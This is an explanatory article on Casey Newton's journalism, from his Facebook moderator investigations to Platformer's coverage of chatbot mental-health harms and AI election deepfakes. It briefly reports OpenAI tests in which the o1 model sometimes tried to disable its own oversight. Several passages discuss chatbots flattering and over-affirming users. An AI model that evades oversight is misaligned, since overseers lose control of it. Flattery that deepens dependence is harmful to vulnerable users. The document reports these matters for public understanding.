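# Casey Newton on trust and safety, from Facebook's moderators to generative AI

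## The Facebook moderator investigations and Platformer's move to AI

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist best known for reporting on social networks and the harm people suffer on them. He covered Silicon Valley for the technology site The Verge from 2013 to 2020, and in 2019 he published two investigations there into the moderators who review posts for Facebook. In October 2020 he founded Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies and their effects on society, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Newton therefore came to AI with habits he had formed while covering Facebook. It is an open question how well they suit the new subject, since a chatbot produces its own words, while Facebook's moderators were judging what users had posted.

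### Why Facebook hired thousands of moderators

"Trust and safety" is the industry's name for writing and enforcing rules against harm to users of an online service, and for the company teams that do this work. Content moderation is the part of the work that involves deciding whether a user's post stays up, comes down, or gets a label or restriction. The person deciding is often a contract moderator, who reviews posts for a company such as Facebook but is employed by an outside firm. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, or TBIJ (2025), puts the number of moderators at tens of thousands worldwide and notes that much of what they see is mundane.

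Facebook expanded this workforce after the 2016 US presidential election. Newton told the public-radio interview program Fresh Air in July 2019 that Russian operators had used fake accounts to spread inflammatory posts and organize events that real Americans attended. Hoaxes often drew more views than accurate news, and Facebook had failed to see how widespread this all was. In May 2017, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would add to its 4,500 moderators. By the end of 2018, according to Newton's first investigation, *The Trauma Floor* (2019), more than 30,000 people worked on safety and security at Facebook, about half of them moderators.

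Contract labor let Facebook staff more than 20 sites around the clock, in over 50 languages, at a fraction of what its own employees cost. Until about 2017, most of the work took place outside the United States. Facebook then opened sites in Phoenix, Austin, Tampa and elsewhere because it thought Americans would better understand American slang and politics. Newton told Fresh Air that this worked less well than the company had hoped. Moderators described colleagues who did not know who Senator Ted Cruz was or what a refugee is.

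### "The Trauma Floor"

The Verge published *The Trauma Floor* on February 25, 2019. Over three months Newton had interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, the professional services firm that ran the Phoenix site, where about 1,000 people moderated content for Facebook. All had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Newton gave them pseudonyms. They earned $15 an hour, $4 above Arizona's minimum wage, or $28,800 a year. The median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock.

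The article centers on how Facebook measured the work. Moderators had to decide whether each post broke the rules and, if so, which one. Removing a post that deserved removal but citing the wrong reason counted as an error. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel spent under 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his count fell into the 200s.

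Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions for audit. Another Cognizant employee, known as a QA (for quality assurance), checked them, and full-time Facebook staff then checked some of the QA's rulings. QAs earned a dollar an hour more than moderators. The accuracy score was the share of audited decisions that these reviewers judged correct. Facebook's target was 95 percent. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s and was at about 92 when the article appeared. A moderator whose own score fell below 95 risked losing the job.

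With 50 audited posts, a third error lowers the score to 94. A moderator who agreed with the auditors 97 percent of the time in the long run would still, by chance, have three or more errors in about one in five samples of that size. Newton does not make this calculation, but it helps explain why moderators fought over single rulings. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back," and Cognizant had recently made appeals harder by requiring a more senior contractor to approve each one. A former QA whom Newton calls Randy said that moderators had waited by his car five or six times in a year and threatened to beat him unless he changed a ruling, and he began bringing a concealed gun to work.

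Miguel had a more basic complaint about the score. "This number is fake," he told Newton. It measured whether the auditor agreed with him, so if they both let an obvious heroin sale stand, the decision counted as correct.

Agreement was hard to reach because moderators had to work from several sources of guidance. Facebook had public rules, a longer internal version and 15,000 words of commentary on difficult cases. During breaking news, moderators also tried to reach a consensus among themselves. Near-daily updates came through Workplace, Facebook's product for offices, which ranked posts by engagement rather than by date. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of the feed. Some of the rules were odd. Moderators left up a post calling for the sterilization of autistic people because autism was not a protected characteristic,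 but they would have removed the same post about men. Cognizant managers discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook, so the company sometimes made up policy. Three former moderators recalled a team leader who allowed images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

Cognizant controlled the working day just as closely. Moderators had two 15-minute breaks, a 30-minute lunch and nine minutes of "wellness time" to step away from their desks after seeing something upsetting. They logged each absence through a browser extension. Hundreds of employees shared a few toilets, so several people used their wellness time to go to the bathroom until managers forbade it. Managers also told Muslim employees not to use the time for prayer. A person familiar with one case told Newton that the worker had asked for more than 40 minutes a day, which Cognizant considered excessive.

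Several moderators described symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, which can result from witnessing other people's trauma and can look identical to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A woman whom Newton calls Chloe had a panic attack during training after watching a video of a man being stabbed to death, and she had more attacks after leaving the job. Randy was diagnosed with PTSD and generalized anxiety disorder. Cognizant stopped providing counseling on the day a worker quit or lost their job. Some moderators also came to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed. Randy no longer believed that the September 11 attacks were terrorism, and six people said that conspiracy theories were often well received at work.

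Facebook said these stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. Bob Duncan, who ran Cognizant's moderation business in North America, said that recruiters showed applicants examples of what they would see, and promised to investigate the safety and management problems. Facebook also pointed to the contractors' full healthcare benefits and wages at least 20 percent above the minimum. It invited Newton to a moderation site in Phoenix, the first in America it had let a reporter visit. Five volunteers spoke to him there with their boss sitting beside them. They said they felt safe and supported, and one called most of the material "mild, very mild." A counselor spoke of "post-traumatic growth," in which some people come out of a trauma stronger.

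Newton acknowledged that everyone he met on the visit seemed to care about the staff, but he objected to the call-center model, which has people paid customer-service wages make decisions about speech and safety. He also noted that Facebook preferred to talk about AI that might one day reduce its need for moderators, a day he judged to be "very far away."

### The Tampa follow-up

In June 2019 The Verge published "Bodies in Seats," about Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. Newton again interviewed twelve current and former workers, and this time three former moderators broke their nondisclosure agreements to speak on the record. Named sources are harder for a company to dismiss. Shawn Speagle, one of the three, told Newton about a video of teenagers beating an iguana to death. Speagle had been diagnosed with PTSD that February. He said he went to the site's counselor, who told him he did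 not really know how to help.

A former employee told Newton that Facebook was paying Cognizant $200 million over two years, in a passage of the article reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Interviews with Contract Moderators for Facebook Describe PTSD*. Tampa's accuracy target was 98 percent, compared with 95 percent in the Phoenix article, which allows one error in a sample of 50. According to a summary in Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local paper, the site had about 800 moderators and scored 92 percent, the lowest of Facebook's North American sites.

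In the most serious case, Keith Utley, a 42-year-old moderator, collapsed at his desk on the night of March 9, 2018, and died of an apparent heart attack. The building had no defibrillator. Colleagues told Newton that Utley had been under great stress about keeping his job. Cognizant replied that nothing indicated a connection between the death and the work, and the interviews cannot establish one. They are better evidence on the lack of a defibrillator and on how little managers told the staff afterward.

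Workers also described filthy bathrooms and desks, fights, and sexual harassment. In a statement that appears in CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*, Cognizant treated these as ordinary personnel matters for a large employer and added that the Tampa facility was "no different." After the first article, Facebook had already promised workers $3 more an hour, along with better psychological screening and resilience training. Newton told Fresh Air that the raise was a good start but not enough, and that it would not take effect before the summer of 2020.

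Facebook had also hired a psychologist, Chris Harrison, to lead a resilience team. Newton asked him how much disturbing material is too much for one person. Harrison replied that science had not established a threshold, that the company needed to know, and that the question would keep him up at night. Facebook was setting production and accuracy standards for thousands of people without knowing how much of the material they could safely view.

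### Cognizant's exit and the settlement

On October 30, 2019, Cognizant announced that it would leave much of the content moderation business. Newton's report was headlined *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* (2019). Cognizant told The Verge that the work was not in line with its "strategic vision" and did not cite the investigations as a reason. *Facebook contractor Cognizant to exit some content moderation businesses*, a Reuters story in The Wire, put the loss at about 6,000 jobs and reported that Cognizant would keep some moderation work. Cognizant was also cutting up to 7,000 jobs in other units while its financial customers were spending less. The investigations very probably made the contract less attractive, but Cognizant was reorganizing and had other reasons to drop it.

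The exit did little for the people in the articles. St. Pete Catalyst reported that layoffs at the Tampa site would begin on February 29, 2020, which was months before Facebook's raise was due.

Selena Scola, who had moderated for Facebook through a different contractor, had already sued in California in 2018, and *The Trauma Floor* mentions the suit as unresolved. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting or denying harm, according to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook will pay millions to content moderators who suffer PTSD at work* (2020). Tubefilter (2020) reported that 11,250 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida would each get at least $1,000, with a further $1,500 for anyone with one diagnosis related to the work and up to $6,000 for people with several. The moderators' lawyer, Steven Williams, writes in *Three Brave Content Moderators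 Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands* that the class had grown to more than 14,000 by the time the court gave final approval in 2021.

That comes to about $3,700 a person before legal fees. The whole sum was less than one day of Facebook's profit, based on the $6.9 billion it earned in the last quarter before *The Trauma Floor* appeared. The required workplace changes may have been worth more to moderators, since they applied to all of Facebook's moderation in the United States. But contractors could still ask for more hours, and within weeks of the agreement Accenture, another of Facebook's contractors, added 48 minutes to the shifts of many North American moderators, according to The Intercept (2020).

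### The method and its limits

Other reporters had covered content moderation before Newton. Adrian Chen described moderators' working conditions in Wired in 2014, and Motherboard and Radiolab examined how hard the rules were to apply. Newton combined the two subjects. He started with a written rule and showed how a moderator had to enforce it in 30 seconds, then asked who was harmed by this work and what the company knew about that harm. The score, the audit sample and the nine minutes are facts about how Facebook and its contractor ran the system, and they do not depend on how any one moderator felt.

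The evidence on harm is weaker. Newton spoke to about two dozen of some 15,000 moderators worldwide, at two sites run by the same contractor. Many had approached him, and people with a grievance are more likely to do that. Such interviews can establish that moderators developed PTSD, but not how many did. Newton acknowledged on Fresh Air that an average moderator might see only a handful of very upsetting posts in a day, while some people in the more graphic queues saw over a hundred, so the moderator in Phoenix who called the work mild may have been describing his own job accurately.

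Later reporting made it less likely that Phoenix and Tampa were merely two badly run offices. In the Guardian article *Revealed* (September 2019), Alex Hern reported similar accounts from Berlin, including that hate speech and fake news had pushed some colleagues toward the far right. The Verge's *Google and YouTube moderators speak out* (2019) found lasting psychological harm among people who reviewed violent extremism for YouTube in Austin. Moderators told The Washington Post, in an article carried by HeraldNet, that constant accuracy checks put as much pressure on them as a quota would. These accounts also come from interviews, so they extend the pattern to more workplaces but don't establish how common the problems were.

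Outside criticism of Facebook may have added to the pressure on moderators. In his first article, Newton traces the company's fixation on accuracy to years of complaints that it removed too little or too much. Those complaints do not explain the shortage of toilets or why counseling stopped when a worker left the job.

### From platforms to AI

Newton had been writing a daily newsletter since October 2017, when revelations about foreign manipulation of social networks led him to stop assuming they were harmless fun. In his account of Platformer's remit, he says he then began covering the platforms as "quasi-states." He describes the years to 2021 as a time of foreign interference, misinformation and content moderation, and lists the rise of AI first among the themes that followed. He now calls the newsletter a daily live blog of "Silicon Valley's AI era." A March 2025 column on chatbots and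 loneliness belongs to this later period.

Newton set out his position on AI in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divides critics into two camps, those who think that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "real and dangerous," and joins the second. To argue that AI is real, he cites ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's planned spending and a list of working applications. To argue that it is dangerous, he cites Amazon's security chief, who had seen attempted attacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, and OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which sometimes tried to disable its own oversight. In his one direct comparison with his old beat, he writes that no one can guarantee that a chatbot will be honest or harmless, but that Facebook cannot guarantee that of its network either, and most people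 adjust their expectations. The column draws on company figures, published documents and a conference, and has no inside source who, like Miguel, could explain how the official number came about.

Newton's main example of the first camp was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus agreed that AI needs a regulator and that society should prepare for more dangerous systems. But he rejected the two camps as a false choice, because an unreliable system can still do harm, for instance by producing propaganda. He also objected that Newton had linked him to the view that superintelligence might never arrive, when he had told Newton by email that same day that human-level AI would come, but not soon. The column does report later that Marcus expects powerful AI eventually,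 but the earlier passage misdescribes his view. Newton defended his framing in a follow-up for paying subscribers, and Marcus replied again in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. Models have kept improving quickly since then, which counts against Marcus's forecast of diminishing returns but not against his objection to the two camps.

By 2026 Platformer regularly covered existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One subheadline describes the subject as a former "fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" that everyone now discusses. Another reads, "The AI industry is begging for a slowdown. Maybe we should listen?"

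Newton discloses a conflict of interest at the top of his AI columns. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), he writes "My fiancé works at Anthropic" and links to a fuller ethics statement. The disclosure is directly relevant to that column, which criticizes Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of powerful AI, because Zuckerberg's company, Meta, competes with Anthropic. Critics had already called Newton too close to the industry. Marcus's second reply quotes the writer Ed Zitron, who accused Newton of repeating Zuckerberg's talking points to keep his access. That accusation dates from 2024 or earlier and concerns Meta, not Anthropic.

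The contract workers who label training data and rate models' answers are AI companies' counterpart to the Phoenix moderators. None of the dozen recent items on Newton's Platformer page in the fall of 2026 is about them, although such a short list is weak evidence about six years of coverage.

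## Chatbots and users' mental health

In March 2025, Newton asked in the Platformer column *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* whether AI companies would learn from social networks' mistakes. The column starts with an unresolved dispute. The US Surgeon General had warned in 2023 that social networks can harm young people's mental health, while other studies found no measurable effect on the population. Dozens of states passed restrictions anyway, and courts blocked most of them on First Amendment grounds.

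Newton expected chatbots to become more engaging than social media feeds because they adapt to each user, speak in realistic voices and affirm almost everything a user tells them. He thought most people would probably be fine, but a compelling companion chatbot, used as a friend or partner, might draw a minority away from human company. That might leave them lonelier and dependent on something they had to keep paying for. The companion apps Replika and Nomi sold subscriptions that gave the chatbot a longer "memory" of the user. Newton concluded that chatbot makers had become partly responsible for their users' mental health.

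In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, alleging that it was to blame for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Newton interviewed her on Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast he co-hosts. Her account, like those of the Facebook moderators, could not show how common such harm was. The research behind the March column tried to measure the wider pattern, and this time a company had helped produce and publish the work.

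### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies together. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3 million conversations through 25 automated classifiers. Each classifier used a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users," who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. A separate pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

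Emotional use was rare and concentrated among a small number of users. Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority seldom or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number in the top tenth triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it.

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic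 use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, or about 109 per group.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. For the same amount of use, people with either the neutral or the engaging voice did better than people with text, although this advantage faded as use increased. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. This counts against Newton's suggestion that the findings mattered less for OpenAI because it presents ChatGPT as a productivity tool.

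The trial randomized the chatbot and the topic, so it can support causal claims about those, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. The heavier users may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they could not adjust for events during the trial, such as a breakup or a lost job. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness may have come from the season or the holidays.

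The link was also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in socializing, so time accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. Both studies excluded people who reported being under 18, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so they provide no evidence about cases like that of Garcia's son.

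Newton reports the main findings correctly and quotes Jason Phang of OpenAI calling them correlations from a preliminary study, but he gets some details wrong. He writes that the first study covered more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people who had agreed to participate. The 4 million figure comes from the abstract of the first version that Phang and colleagues released, but the main text of that version gives 3 million. The 4,076 figure is the number of survey responses. Most of the conversations came from other people, and the researchers could match survey answers with mostly English conversations for only about 400 users. Newton also defines power users in both studies as the top 10 percent by time spent, but the first study used a different definition.

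A more important problem with Newton's interpretation is his claim that the studies suggest lonely people are more likely to seek bonds with chatbots. He rightly says that the studies do not show heavy use causing loneliness, but they do not establish the reverse either. Participants who socialized less at the start of the trial later used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09.

### Newton's remedies and the tarot chatbot

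Newton wanted companies to look for early signs of an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot, and thought classifiers like OpenAI's were a promising way to find them. He suggested borrowing "nudges" from social networks for people who spend several hours a day in an app. He also said lawmakers should warn companies against getting lonely users hooked and then charging them more to stay in touch with their companion. The first two ideas require someone to decide how much use is too much. Facebook's psychologist had no such threshold for disturbing posts in 2019, and the new studies did not provide one for chatbots.

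Newton praises OpenAI for funding and publishing this research. He had long wanted Meta to do more such work, but he writes that it did far less after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its internal research in 2021. OpenAI had other warnings besides the studies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails in the same month as Newton's column. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

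Despite the risks, Newton thought chatbots "should be a net positive in many people's lives," because most people get too little emotional support. He may be right, but a trial in which everyone used a chatbot could not test his claim.

Many readers, including some who had worked at social networks, replied that AI companies would certainly not learn from those networks. Newton offered a counterexample the next day in Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*. In the fall of 2024, Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Anthropic's Claude to create AI characters who would chat with anyone on Instagram. They tried a math tutor, a financial adviser and a life coach, among others. The chats were free at first, but after a certain number of messages the bot sent a payment link and asked for a few dollars to continue.

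The only character to show much promise was a tarot reader named Iris Winter. The bot received thousands of messages, and the founders, Whiting and Ockner, noticed that a significant number of users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others expressed thoughts of self-harm. A small group talked to the bot constantly. Whiting and Ockner had meant it as entertainment, and they shut it down.

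Newton calls the story a parable about responsible development. The bot also asked for money once a user was deep in conversation, a small example of the business model he had criticized a day earlier. The founders could see what was happening and had no venture investors to answer to, so they could quit far more easily than a large company could. Fortune's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) describes another founder, who closed the startup Yara AI after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health issues.

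### The crisis arrives

By August 2025, Platformer's headline wording had gone from "could spark" to ["The chatbot mental health crisis is here."](#) That month, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The judge in Garcia's case had already let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The First Amendment had stopped many of the social media laws in Newton's March column.

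Another Platformer column that August took up therapy chatbots. According to its standfirst, they can clearly benefit people, but "states may have good reason to intervene anyway." Illinois and Nevada had banned the use of AI to treat mental health, and Utah had limited it, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). Many of these laws did not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which is a large gap. The psychiatrist Tom Insel told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of ChatGPT users rely on it for mental health support. With roughly 800 million users, that would be 40 to 80 million people.

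In October OpenAI published estimates of serious distress among ChatGPT users, which Newton examined in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. In a given week, 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent. Newton calculated that this amounted to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups may overlap, so these numbers cannot simply be added. The estimates also do not measure how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse. Newton raised that question and noted that the wider mental health crisis had begun before ChatGPT.

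OpenAI had also changed the model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists the aims, which include supporting users' real relationships and not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. A panel of 170 physicians and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the updated model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer bad ones than GPT-4o, an earlier model. But the panel's members disagreed as much as 29 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Facebook's accuracy scores had a similar weakness because they also measured agreement among reviewers, though OpenAI published how often its reviewers disagreed.

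Newton welcomed the data and hoped for an update within a year, but was skeptical about one of OpenAI's sample replies. The reply tells a user who prefers ChatGPT to people that they deserve human connection, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel better. This looked to Newton like a request for a compliment. He also doubted that companies would keep treating dependence as a problem, since they want people to rely on their products. He wrote that some would eventually see emotional dependence as evidence that the product was "working as intended."

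In the same edition, his colleagues Ella Markianos and Lindsey Choo reported that the Raines had amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had shortened safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm to increase engagement. These are still allegations, but they concern what the company knew and chose to do, which was also the most solid part of Newton's Facebook reporting.

### California's law, Character.AI and GPT-4o

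California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, 2025) says operators must disclose that the companion is a chatbot, have a protocol for preventing certain harmful content, and report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243, first child safety rules for AI chatbots* adds that chatbots must remind children every three hours that they are talking to AI, and that people injured by a violation can sue. The reminder resembles the nudge Newton proposed in March, but it probably would not have reached anyone in the MIT trial, where even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

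SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the lobbying group TechNet thought the law would stifle innovation, while Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups objected to its "industry-friendly exemptions." Platformer asked in a standfirst whether the new guardrails would be enough.

Character.AI soon went further and barred under-18s from chatting with its characters from November 25, though they could still make videos with them, according to BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. Safety campaigners welcomed the change but said the company should never have offered the feature to children. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the design features behind emotional dependence remained, for adults as well as children. An age limit also did not help the heavy users in the two studies, who were all adults.

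In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle her lawsuit against Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's "Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy" (October 2026).

Some users loved GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, many of them posted about their loss and distress, Undark (2025) reported. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In the company's own survey in November 2024, power users had been slightly more likely than others to expect to be upset if ChatGPT's personality changed. A company that removes a companion it considers unsafe may therefore hurt the users most attached to it, a problem Facebook's moderators rarely faced when they took down a post.

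### How well the social media comparison fits

A chatbot writes its own messages, usually in a conversation that only the user sees, so no bystander can report them. The harm may also not be in any single message. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) describes the danger as a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable or misses a small warning sign. A filter that checks messages one by one could approve every message in such a conversation.

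Companies also train chatbots to be agreeable, and users prefer them that way. In a Stanford experiment that Newton cites in his October column, more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who received flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated the answers more highly and trusted the chatbots more. A company that used such ratings to improve its chatbot would tend to make the flattery worse.

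OpenAI, however, can retrain a model to change how it answers everyone, while Facebook could only remove or restrict what its users wrote. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that human reviewers examine conversations in which a user plans to harm others. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of these conversations.

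Of the arguments in the social media debate, those about product design apply best to chatbots. After verdicts in social media trials in the spring of 2026, Newton published a column with a standfirst stating that "it's possible to regulate platform design while also protecting speech." A chatbot's reminders, prices, memory and tendency to flatter are all design choices.

Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* argues that a segment by the comedian John Oliver, and mainstream reporting in general, are repeating the mistakes of the social media debate. It does not criticize Newton. The article argues that suicide has many causes and that people in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. It adds that some people tell a machine what they would never tell a person, and may find a sudden referral to a hotline cold or judgmental.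 The article defends Nomi's practice of keeping its chatbot in character during sensitive conversations, which the company's head, Alex Cardinell, had explained on Hard Fork. It also cites a study in which over 90 percent of young people who had used chatbots for mental health support found them helpful.

Newton avoids several of these faults in his columns. He calls the research correlational, acknowledges that distressed people can find comfort in chatbots, and notes that users can easily ignore hotline messages. The headline that the crisis "is here" is closer to what Techdirt dislikes. Techdirt's survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Stanford volunteers preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Earlier warning signs do not rule out a chatbot making things worse, just as a moderator's previous anxiety would not have cleared Facebook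 of responsibility.

The disagreement over liability is harder to settle. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, argue that the threat of lawsuits could lead companies to shut down conversations that help people. Techdirt says social networks reacted to similar pressure by making discussion of suicide less visible. Section 230, the US law that largely shields platforms from liability for users' posts, may not cover what a chatbot writes. A reader commented on the Techdirt article that such a shield would protect careless companies as well as careful ones, and that the law should punish negligence but not honest attempts to help. OpenAI announced its biggest changes to ChatGPT's handling of distress within about two months of the Raine lawsuit. The timing does not prove the suit caused them, but so far OpenAI has responded to legal pressure by working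 on these conversations rather than refusing to have them.

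## AI-generated hoaxes and election misinformation

Misinformation was one of Newton's main subjects long before chatbots. In 2016, Russian operators needed people to write their posts and run their fake accounts. Generative AI could later do much of that work for almost nothing.

### What Platformer expected

The subheading of Platformer's 2023 column *Generative AI is already testing platforms’ limits* mentions "a phony Tank Man, and a flood of garbage books." Tank Man is the unidentified protester who stood in front of a line of tanks near Beijing's Tiananmen Square in 1989. Another early Platformer column, *The AI is eating itself*, drew on a survey of the web by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent had found whole spam sites written with ChatGPT and a job posting for an "AI editor" who would produce 200 to 250 articles a week.

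According to the standfirst of Platformer's *How authoritarian governments are using generative AI*, at least 16 countries were using synthetic media to mislead their citizens. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy, gave the same figure for the year to May 2023. Context's article on that finding, *AI supercharges disinformation and censorship, report warns*, says only that people had used generative AI in at least 16 countries to distort information on political or social issues, which does not mean that the government was responsible in each. Freedom House thought its count was probably too low.

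In December 2023, Newton nevertheless predicted in Platformer's *14 predictions about 2024* that the American presidential race would be full of synthetic media and that it "mostly doesn't matter." He argued that journalists would debunk fake videos of the candidates as they appeared and that most platforms would limit their spread. He thought AI might do more damage behind the scenes, for example by helping hackers write the deceptive emails that start a hack-and-leak operation.

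A month later the newsletter's tone was more anxious. Platformer's *OpenAI makes an election plan* recounts how a fake audio recording spread in Slovakia shortly before the 2023 parliamentary election, during a moratorium on media coverage. In the recording, the liberal opposition leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to be planning to buy votes. Šimečka lost after leading in the exit polls, though nobody could determine how much the recording had contributed. In Britain, deepfakes of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had reached as many as 400,000 views on Facebook. Platformer had assumed that the press would debunk fakes of national leaders and that platforms, fearing governments, would remove them quickly. Meta said it had taken down most of the Sunak videos before the Guardian reported on them, but many people had already seen them.

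OpenAI's plan borrowed heavily from social networks' rules. It banned chatbots that impersonate real people or institutions, and applications that mislead people about when, where or whether they can vote. It also banned tools for political campaigning until the company knew more about how well its models could persuade individuals. Platformer praised the plan and noted that OpenAI was banning some uses before they caused a disaster.

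The column also cited the laws on AI in campaign ads that five states had passed as a reason for hope. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. A disclosure rule can constrain campaigns that obey the law, but it would hardly have stopped whoever made the Slovakian recording.

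Company rules have a similar weakness if nobody enforces them. The standfirst of Platformer's *How platforms can make our politics resilient to AI* says that OpenAI was not enforcing its own rules, but that other platforms "may protect us from its mistakes." A fake does limited harm if the networks that carry it stop it from spreading. This idea comes from content moderation, and Newton's election prediction also relied on it.

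### What happened in the 2024 elections

In December 2024, Newton graded his election forecast "Right" in Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025*. He offered no evidence, but later research mostly supports him.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected studies of elections on several continents. Of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, about 1 percent contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. In the United States, about 6 percent of the misleading items that the News Literacy Project collected involved AI. These figures cover only fakes that somebody recognized, so they may miss the most convincing ones. Simon and Altay want much better data, but they conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtler ones. They acknowledge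 that they were skeptics before 2024.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a WIRED database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 involved no intent to deceive. A California candidate who had lost his voice, for instance, openly used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of hiring a video editor or voice actor to make something similar without AI, and the estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. A human impersonator, for example, could have recorded the fake call in which President Biden seemed to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

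They argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that people mostly seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe. The argument is convincing for political campaigns, which can easily spend a few hundred dollars on a fake, but that price might well deter a bored prankster or someone who wants to make a thousand different fakes.

So Newton was right that synthetic media would not matter much, though whether the election was "full" of it is harder to say. His reasons may also have been wrong. He had credited fact-checkers and platforms, while Simon and Altay stress how hard it is to change anyone's vote by any means. A headline in his own newsletter, Platformer, *Why fact-checking fails to stop deepfakes*, fits poorly with his confidence in fact-checkers.

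Newton's forecasts about machine-written text had mixed results. He had expected AI "sludge" to take so much advertising money from publishers that more journalists would lose their jobs. At least 1,000 journalists lost their jobs in 2024, but eight times as many had lost theirs in 2023. He judged that search results did get worse, but more because of Google's AI summaries than because of spam.

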